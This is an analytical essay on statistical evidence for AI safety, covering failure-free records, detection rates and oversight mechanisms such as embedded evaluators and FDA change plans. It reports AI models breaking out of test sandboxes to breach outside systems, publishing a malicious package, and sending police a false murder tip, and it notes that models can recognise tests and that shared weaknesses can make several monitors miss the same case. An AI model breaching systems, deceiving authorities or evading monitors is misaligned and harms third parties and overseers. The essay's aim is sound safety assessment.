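When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about even odds of surviving another 1,000, but only a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must first observe a billion failure-free hours, which takes about 114,000 years on one system. The rule of three, which uses 95 per cent confidence, would require three times as long.

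The target is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini note. An assessor who starts with a favourable opinion can test for less time, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. For example, an assessor who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000 hours, must believe roughly that before testing begins.

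Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) by calculating how long testers would wait for a first failure. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The average wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000.

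AI developers can accumulate test time faster than aircraft manufacturers because they can easily copy a model. A million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months. But a developer would probably replace the model before the test ended, and somebody would have to judge whether each copy had behaved safely. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) made a similar point about ordinary software. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was now whether people could trust the simulation and the judging of its results.

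Butler and Finelli also warned against using redundancy, like an airliner's backup systems, to get around the problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion hours. But suppose they share a weakness and actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal this, so the testers would keep believing the pair was a thousand times as reliable as it is. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it multiplies the miss rates of two monitors when the same misleading chain of thought can cause both to miss a problem.

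### Six models in a year

These calculations all assume that p stays the same. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli dismissed using a changing failure rate because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time, and it was not feasible to measure even a constant rate.

Suppose a developer releases six models in a year, and each completes a million tasks without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the upper bound on each model's failure rate is three in a million. Pooling the six records lowers the bound to one in two million, which is one-sixth as high.

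The pooled figure is a valid bound on the average failure rate of the six models. It applies to the newest model only if that model is no worse than the earlier ones. If it is worse, the first five might have been harmless while the sixth fails three times in a million, and the combined record would look the same.

An assessor might accept an intermediate assumption, such as that a new model is at most k times as bad as any earlier one. The bound for the sixth model is then 3/(1 + 5/k) in a million. A seventh model has no record on the day of its release, but the records of the other six give it a bound of k/2 in a million.

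| Assumption about a new model | Sixth model, after a million clean tasks | Seventh model, on the day of release |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than any earlier model | 0.5 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| At most twice as bad | 0.9 in a million | 1 in a million |
| At most ten times as bad | 2 in a million | 5 in a million |
| None | 3 in a million | No bound |

Old records therefore provide some evidence even if new models may be somewhat worse. But the value of k has to come from elsewhere, because clean records cannot show how much worse the next model might be.

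New capabilities make it hard to justify giving any particular weight to a record without accidents. A model that cannot break out of a sandbox will have a perfect record of staying inside, and adding more such models lengthens the record without providing any evidence about the first model that can break out. For example, clean records from models that could not break out of a browser's sandbox provided no evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which could break out.

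New uses have a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Task length can matter too. If an agent's failures increase in proportion to the hours it works, and its tasks become eight times as long, a bound of three failures per million tasks becomes 24 per million.

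A million tasks may also amount to far fewer than a million independent trials, for instance if many are nearly identical. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that assessors need further evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a clean record. For an AI model, one such explanation is that it recognised the tests.

Developers also change models because something has gone wrong, and may then want to restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an earlier result by Littlewood and David Wright that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious. A repair can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, in some large programs with a long history of repairs, another repair eventually becomes as likely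 to reduce reliability as to improve it. It is unclear whether retraining an AI model follows the same pattern, but a developer who restarts the count assumes that it does not.

### How bad would a failure be?

A record without failures can be used to bound how often a system fails, but it can't show how much harm a failure would do, because it contains none to examine. If customers give a model a billion tasks a year, a bound of three failures per million tasks allows up to 3,000 failures a year. That might be tolerable if each one spoiled a spreadsheet, and intolerable if even one gave an agent uncontrolled access to a hospital's network.

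When an Airbus A330 touched down in Taipei on 14 June 2020, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously, and the crew lost the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. They braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had by then supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other known case of this failure. For a clean record of that length, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 2.9 million flights, which is compatible with one failure in 8.7 million. The earlier flights were good evidence that such a failure was rare, but they did not show that it would disable three ways of stopping the aircraft at once.

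### Failures out of how many?

The rule of three also requires knowing n, the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of this denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reports of AI harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting and reporting more failures, or twice as much AI may be in use. Nobody can tell which without the denominator.

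It is often unclear what to count when calculating an accident rate. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting every model output, every clinician's decision in response to one, or every patient visit during which an AI system is running. The same number of injuries would give a different rate for each. Hiring software is extremely common among large American employers, but they do not have to disclose how many individual decisions it influences.

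The rate of break-ins by Anthropic's models depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 test sessions, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million test records, or one in 120 million. That later rate rises to one in 2.3 million if the denominator includes only the 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which a break-in requires. None of these rates is wrong, but a company could make its models look thousands of times safer by choosing the largest denominator. Similarly, OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without the number of runs in which one could have happened.

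Autonomous vehicles are Santoro's exception, because companies record the miles their cars drive and US federal rules require them to report crashes. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. This is the company's own analysis, but it uses the required crash reports, and other researchers can check it.

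Waymo had no crashes of this severity in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its crash rate there is 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. It also had none in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but over that shorter distance the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have been expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, so they too could have had none by luck. The Atlanta record is therefore too short to show by itself that the cars are safer.

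Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so even 271 million miles without one would only just support a claim to match that rate. Analysts also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The cars and their surroundings change too. In July, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driverless operation in four new cities, at first carrying only employees, and that it was starting to drive a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It is sensible to treat an old record this way, as a reason to begin cautiously in new conditions and collect a new record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research that formalizes this approach by tying each stage of deployment to the period of safe operation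 that the evidence so far supports. An AI developer could likewise increase an agent's customers or permissions in stages, but it would need a count of tasks as reliable as Waymo's count of miles.

### Evidence from before the record began

A reasonable objection is that assessors never start from complete ignorance. They usually know how engineers designed and checked a system, and this can make a short record much more convincing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper about events that have not yet happened, concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and argues that assessors should use all the information they have.

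Littlewood and Strigini came to think that good engineering practice is evidence of a particular kind. Careful design and checking aim to leave no faults at all, so they support a probability that the software is perfect, and do not directly support any particular failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how to combine this probability with a clean record. Let P be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and suppose that otherwise it fails with probability q on each demand. After n clean demands, the chance of n more is

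[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(2n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest chance of another clean period as long as the last. If q were high, the software would probably have failed already, and if q were tiny, it would probably not fail soon, so the worst value is in between. When P is 0.5, the chance of another such period is at least 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the assessor who knew nothing. When P is 0.9, it is at least 97 per cent. But when P is only 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is 48 per cent, so such weak evidence adds almost nothing.

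A single dangerous failure reduces P to zero, and the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a virtue, because people lose confidence when a supposedly faultless product fails.

The starting assumptions can matter as much as the tests. In one comparison in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, meeting the same target required 4,602 failure-free demands under a common assumption and between about 47,000 and 52,000 under deliberately pessimistic ones. Conversely, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for autonomous vehicles to a feasible level.

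Neither certification nor a developer's record is a sure basis for such confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) report in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that the standard for the most critical aircraft software has 71 objectives, but they were still proposing experiments to test the theory behind this kind of certification. A developer's past successes are also weaker support than they look. If its last n products all met some demanding standard, and an assessor knows nothing else, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use puts the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six successful models, the seventh still has a one in eight chance of not meeting the standard, and this assumes that all seven are similar.

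Developers of frontier models mostly have a different kind of evidence about how they built them. They can show how they trained a model, how it behaved in tests, what its written reasoning contained and, to a limited extent, what happened inside it. Some of this is informative. For instance, the newer Claude models' better results in Anthropic's Siren tests are evidence that they fail less often in those tests. But they still failed sometimes, so they are not free of the fault. A developer could count only faults that could lead to a catastrophe as dangerous, and claim that a model has none. It would then need to know how often similar evidence about earlier models had proved correct, and no developer has a long enough series of similar models to check this.

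The simpler software around a model is a better candidate for such claims, because it can stay the same when the developer replaces the model. For example, a developer could trigger the mechanism that stops a model's output 4,602 times and, if it worked every time, claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. That claim would hold for ordinary use, but not if the model were looking for a way to make the mechanism fail.

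## How many incidents could have gone unnoticed?

A test of the stopping mechanism with no observed failures is evidence that it works only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Such a failure is easy to notice because an engineer can see whether the model's output has stopped. It is much harder to notice that an agent has broken into a stranger's computer. The detection probability therefore matters for such incidents. It is the chance that someone who could report an incident notices it if it happens.

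### What a year of silence is worth

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a system is safe or unsafe. A safe system causes no incidents. An unsafe one causes five a year on average, at random times, and people detect each of them with probability d. The number of detected incidents in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of random events with a steady average rate. Its mean is 5d, and the chance that it equals zero is

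P(silence | unsafe) = e^(−5d)

A safe system is certain to be silent, so a year of silence favours "safe" over "unsafe" by

1 / e^(−5d) = e^(5d)

If people detect 90 per cent of incidents, the ratio is e^4.5, or about 90 to 1. If they detect 10 per cent, it is e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. The last column of the table shows what an assessor who thought "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely before the silent year should believe after it.

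| Share of incidents detected | Chance of a silent year if the system is unsafe | Silence favours "safe" by | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 148 to 1 | 99 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 90 to 1 | 99 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 8 per cent | 12 to 1 | 92 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent | 1.6 to 1 | 62 per cent |

Even perfect detection gives only 148 to 1, because an unsafe system can go a year without an incident by chance. Nine silent years with 10 per cent detection provide as much evidence as one silent year with 90 per cent detection. A reactor can stay much the same for nine years, but developers replace frontier models within months.

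The rule of three needs a similar correction. If people notice only a share d of failures, and they notice none in n tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(n × d). If they notice 10 per cent of failures, the bound is ten times as high as if they noticed all of them.

Assessors rarely know d, the share of incidents that people detect, and even modest doubt about it weakens the evidence from a silent year, one with no reported incidents. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that people would detect nine incidents in ten, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they would detect only one in ten. The chance of a silent year from an unsafe system is then 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 0.607, or about 7 per cent. A silent year is therefore only about 14 times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one, and most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that people detect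 only one incident in ten.

### A hole in a reactor head

In February 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut down to refuel, and staff found cracks in some of the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. In early March, one of these nozzles tipped sideways during repairs because the steel beside it had corroded away. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack and eaten a cavity about seven inches long and up to five inches wide. The cavity went through the full thickness of the steel, more than six inches, so only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick had been holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

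The leak had left plenty of signs. Staff saw boric acid on the head during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but they blamed leaking joints higher up, which had caused such deposits before. They didn't remove all of it, and what remained hid the metal underneath. From 1999, rust and boric acid clogged air filters inside the containment building, and at times workers had to change them every other day. Unexplained coolant leakage also rose but stayed below the legal limit of one gallon a minute.

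The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that NRC resident inspectors had known about the deposits and the filters without realising what they could mean. The NRC also regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. In late 2001 FirstEnergy cited its past inspections when it argued that the plant could safely run until February, and it later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency. The NRC calculated that the corrosion, together with other faults at the plant, had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage, six times its threshold for a significant precursor.

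If each inspection had an independent 90 per cent chance of revealing the corrosion, two inspections would both miss it only once in 100 times. But the same deposits and the same mistaken explanation misled staff each time. A second reassuring inspection therefore adds very little to the first, and a plant could have many such inspections without anyone learning the state of the metal.

The NRC deserves some credit. Staff were examining the nozzles in 2002 because it had asked owners to look for cracks after engineers found dangerous ones at another plant.

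### Why searchers miss rare things

Inspectors also miss things because they seldom find them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found anything gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find a tool.

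If detection fell from 93 to 70 per cent in the calculation above, the evidence from a silent year would weaken from about 105:1 to about 33:1, which is still strong. But detection declines when incidents are rare, because people search least carefully then, and that is also when they most want to treat silence as reassuring.

The laboratory setup may explain some of these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment but let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with more cluttered, luggage-like pictures, volunteers missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

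Experts, too, miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists examined the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

A computer program does not become careless after finding nothing for a long time, which is a good reason to use one to search AI records. But people usually decide what to do about the cases it flags, and they can make mistakes for other reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some of the practice tasks used to train the company's models, but human reviewers dismissed some of these warnings as false alarms. Flawed tasks therefore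 stayed in training longer than they should have. Overload probably contributed to these mistakes, since Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. Rarity is an unlikely explanation, because the company flagged more than 10 per cent of such tasks that spring.

### Four breaches that nobody noticed

Trouble at another plant prompted the inspection at Davis-Besse, much as the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs. Anthropic started the search two days after OpenAI admitted that the attacking agents were its own. By the next day, 24 July, Anthropic had identified three breaches, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

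The earliest of the three dated from April. A fourth had happened in January, although Anthropic did not know about it yet. So on 22 July, the day before the search began, the company knew of no breaches by its models, though at least four had happened. The two affected organisations that it could reach at first had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package within an hour, but that did not lead Anthropic to the model that published it.

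The same kind of arithmetic that gave the rule of three can show how poor this detection was. If Anthropic's ordinary monitoring caught a share d of such breaches, it would miss all four with probability

(1 − d)^4

This falls below 5 per cent when d is above 0.53. The monitoring therefore probably caught at most about half of such breaches and may have caught almost none.

Anthropic says it watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it used automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of the records. It doesn't give the sample size. Three of the four breaches each occurred in a single run. If Anthropic sampled one run in ten, each of those three had at most a 10 per cent chance of being reviewed. At that rate, finding no breaches in the six months before July would have been almost worthless as evidence that there were none.

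### How good was the search?

The July search was much better than sampling, but it caught only three of the four breaches now known because it did not cover the set of tests that contained the January breach. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, catching three out of four shows only that a search catches at least about 25 per cent of such breaches.

Anthropic later searched 481 million records, including all records from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training tasks and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

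The Next Web's account, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, makes it sound as though the company needed the wide search to discover the four breaches. In fact it already knew of all four, so they served as a check on whether the search worked. If the search catches a share d of such cases, the chance that it finds all four is

d^4

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives d = 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. Finding four out of four therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the search catches at least about 47 per cent of cases like these. To establish 90 per cent, the search would have needed to find all of 29 known cases, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Anthropic had only four real cases, though it could have planted more.

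The lowest detection rate reasonably consistent with the result is 47 per cent, and the true rate may well be higher. Littlewood and Strigini apply the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) to a developer's past products. Here, with n = 4, it would give a five in six chance of catching the next similar case.

The four known breaches may have been easy to find. The seven runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so there were many chances for a sign of trouble to appear. In every incident a single model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. All the tests came from one outside partner, and the people who designed the wide search knew what the four breaches looked like. A short breach, or one in which several agents shared the work and altered their logs, might be much harder to find. Finding four easier breaches would be weak evidence that a harder one would be found. One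 type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed one of the four.

Both stages also had to work for the search to catch an incident. If the automated scan passed on 90 per cent of serious cases and Claude recognised 90 per cent of those, the search would catch 81 per cent. A breach of an internal Anthropic system that left no public web address in the record might never have reached the second stage. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether or how often that happened.

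### What the search does establish

In spite of these doubts, the wide search is real evidence that severe cases were few in the records Anthropic searched. If there were u further cases as severe as the four, the chance that the search would find none of them is

(1 − d)^u

If there were five other breaches, a search with the pessimistic detection rate of 47 per cent would have had about a 4 per cent chance of missing them all, so five or more undiscovered breaches would be surprising. At 90 per cent, two would be surprising. At 10 per cent, it would take 29 to be surprising, but a search that bad would have had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding all four known breaches, unless those were unusually easy to find.

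A handful of hidden cases among 481 million records would be a very low rate. The search also covered many records where nobody had particular reason to expect a breach. An earlier review by the company found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find faulty sandbox settings that models had used, without compromising anything outside. Finding these minor faults makes it more believable that there were no major ones, because it shows that the reviewers could detect problems.

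This evidence covers past models in the records Anthropic chose, not every evaluation, and it can't show how a later model will behave. It also depends on Anthropic's judgement of which cases were "similar or worse". METR's investigation could test that judgement.

### Seventy-two days

Milder incidents can stay hidden after a search for severe ones. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police the false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. That was 72 days after the model sent it and 19 days after the company published the results of its wide search. Those results may still have been correct, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the tip and similar cases as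 much less severe than the breaches.

The tip was harder to recognise as an incident than a break-in. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. A reviewer who checked only for forbidden types of action might have taken this for an ordinary form and missed the incident.

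The police could not easily have discovered the source either. They learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, and they called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find out about the tip and another nine to contact the police. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only those nine days. The Next Web makes a similar point about incident-reporting laws, which apply only once a company knows it has had an incident.

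Slow detection also makes the most recent part of any record look cleaner than it is. Suppose that people eventually find every incident but take four months on average, and that the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so an undiscovered incident is equally likely to come to light in any week. If incidents happen evenly over a period of T months, and the average wait is m months, the share that people have found by the end of the period is

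1 − (m/T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

With m equal to four, this is 68 per cent for a full year but 30 per cent for three months. GPT-6 Astra had a successor in less than three months. An assessor who reviewed a model's record on the day its successor came out could therefore miss most of its incidents, even at a company that would eventually find them all. Waiting another year would make the old model's record more complete, but by then customers would be using another model.

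### When four incidents are better than none

Public incident counts can be misleading when some companies search harder for incidents than others. For example, two developers might run the same number of tests in a year, but one detects 90 per cent of its incidents and reports four, while the other detects 10 per cent and reports none.

The careful developer detected four incidents, so the 95 per cent upper bound on its expected number of detected incidents is about 9.2. Dividing by its detection rate of 0.9 gives a bound of about 10 on its expected number of incidents. The other developer detected none, so the rule of three gives a bound of 3, and dividing by its detection rate of 0.1 gives 30. Its expected number of incidents could therefore plausibly be three times the careful developer's upper bound.

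The developer that hardly looked for incidents could also have had none, and its record can't show whether it had any. An insurer or customer who compared only the published counts would still prefer that developer. To compare developers fairly, they would need each one to publish what it searched, how many known cases the search caught, and what it found.

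## Which mechanisms still work when the technology keeps changing?

The mechanisms that people might borrow differ in how much they need slow change, the condition AI is furthest from meeting. A safety analysis of a model loses most of its value at the next release. But when a developer measures how many known cases its search catches, it learns about the search, which it can keep using after it replaces the model. The mechanisms also rely to different degrees on the other five conditions, such as inspectors' access and people's ability to recognise failures.

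| Mechanism | Conditions it needs most | Does AI meet them? | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Inspectors who understand the company and can reach its systems | Partly, because access depends on agreements with the companies | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Reassessment when capability changes | A list of dangerous abilities; models that do not hide them in tests | Partly, because the lists have gaps and models can recognise tests | Developers' capability thresholds; advance change plans for US medical software |
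| Layered limits on agents | A list of the main ways out; breaches that staff can recognise | Mostly, for the known ways out | Training without internet access at OpenAI; US federal guidance |
| Planted tests of monitors | Breaches that staff can recognise | Mostly, for breaches like earlier ones | Airport screening; an outsider's test of Anthropic's monitors |
| Replay from logs | Access to complete records and to the old model | Often for a single agent, less so for hundreds acting together | Anthropic's re-runs of three incidents |
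| Confidential reporting | Failures that people recognise; outsiders who hear of them | Barely, because reporters lack legal protection | Voluntary US guidance |
| Precursor analysis | Failures that people can grade; slow change | No, because nobody has an agreed model of the path to catastrophe | Proposed warning levels |

The first five mechanisms can work even if next year's model is very different from this year's. Their weaknesses mostly concern who has access and whether anyone would recognise a new kind of failure.

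### Supervising the company

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. These supervisors mainly judge whether the bank's own methods of finding and controlling risks are good enough. They do not approve every loan or trade, but they look more closely at particular figures when an answer seems inadequate.

The law entitles bank supervisors to almost any document a bank holds, and they can sit in on internal meetings and question staff. Large banks send them some figures every day and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors also choose what to pursue, so a bank can't satisfy them by preparing only for the questions it expects. Because each team concentrates on one bank, it learns how that bank usually behaves.

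A supervisor of AI developers could work in much the same way. She might receive a weekly count of actions that a developer's safeguards had blocked, and see that it had tripled since staff began using a new internal model. Without knowing how the model works, she could ask who had looked into the increase, what they found and why they let the work continue. She could ask the same questions about the model's successor.

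METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early attempt to assess companies in this way. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and intends to repeat the assessments periodically, whether or not the companies have released anything. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

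On-site supervisors can still miss a great deal. Dozens of federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, when one of its investment units adopted a new formula for measuring risk. The unit's reported risk fell by almost half, although it was adding to its positions. The bank had told examiners about the formula, and they did not challenge it. The unit later lost about $6 billion. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a new test or monitor that makes the same model look much safer, and a supervisor should question it as closely as she would a new model.

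Supervisors may also come to share the company's view of its risks, or go easy on a firm that might hire them. Economists call this capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up internally. Discretion makes capture worse because outsiders can't easily tell a lenient judgement from a sound one, especially when supervisors keep most of what they learn confidential.

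Bank regulators' defences include rotating staff, restricting moves to the firms those staff have supervised, and sometimes having one team examine the same issue at several banks. Comparing firms would suit AI particularly well because there are so few frontier developers. For example, a team that asked each developer to prove that its hacking tests had no internet connection might have found Anthropic's open connection before the company did.

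### What became of the embedded evaluators

The nearest thing to this in AI began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman then promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access", according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

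Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it has a reason not to upset a partner it hopes to make money with.

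In October Anthropic also gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only organization in the top tier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

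Anthropic justified the scheme by comparing it to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it conceded that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike the companies in such a scheme, banks can't choose their examiners or send them away, and they must pay regulators for supervision whatever the examiners conclude. METR's reliance on donations protects its independence but limits its size. A compulsory fee on frontier developers, paid to a public body, could fund more evaluators without letting each company hire its own.

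*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise exploit, but a long one would make a finding about a fast-changing model much less useful.

In October OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes one of them saying that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, supervisors depend on staff to give them information, and that fear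 could discourage staff from doing so.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models could covertly work against the company and whether it would notice.
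- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how well trained models follow its intentions.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

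This access is valuable because METR will be able to test intermediate versions of a model and may find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

But the assessors have much less freedom than employees do. If someone OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with employees "help you find your blind spots."

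OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

The restrictions matter more in a fast-changing company than at a reactor. When nobody can list the hazards in advance, supervisors need to be able to follow up on problems their instructions don't cover. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to this than anything OpenAI has announced, but neither gives evaluators a legal right to stay.

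### Letting capability decide when to reassess

Supervisors who are always present still have to decide when a model needs a full reassessment. Setting a fixed date works poorly when the time between important changes varies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a method for agreeing in advance on how to handle changes.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. For software that uses AI, the FDA asks that the plan describe the changes, set out how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan and a new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release that version without a new application.

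A hypothetical program examines brain scans and warns a radiologist of possible bleeding. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it each year on scans from more types of scanner. The plan might require each new version to catch at least 92 per cent of bleeds in a set of test scans not used in its training, and to raise false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of the healthy ones. It might also require each version to meet both figures on every type of scanner.

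- The first new version catches 94 per cent and raises false alarms on 7 per cent. The manufacturer can release it.
- The second catches 96 per cent but raises false alarms on 12 per cent. The manufacturer must keep selling the old version or apply for approval.
- For the third, the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours as well. This is a new use outside the plan, so it needs a new application even if the program is very good at it.

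The most useful part for AI is that the FDA accepts the pass mark before anyone knows how the new version will perform. OpenAI, by contrast, was rewriting its own framework while Astra approached the Critical level. The FDA can also require a manufacturer to notify it if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

The rest of the method transfers less well. The brain-scan program has one use, and a doctor can check whether each answer was right. Nobody could write an equally complete test for a frontier model. But a developer could write a good plan for updating the monitor that watches the model, because the monitor has only one task. The plan could specify how many known breaches an updated monitor must catch and how many false alarms it may raise, and an outside body could hold the test cases.

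For the model itself, developers can use a capability trigger, which sets out when a new review has to start, whereas an FDA plan sets out which changes can go ahead without one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required the company to consider a full reassessment once a model had the equivalent of four times as much computing power behind its abilities, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The second trigger was a useful backstop in case the first missed something.

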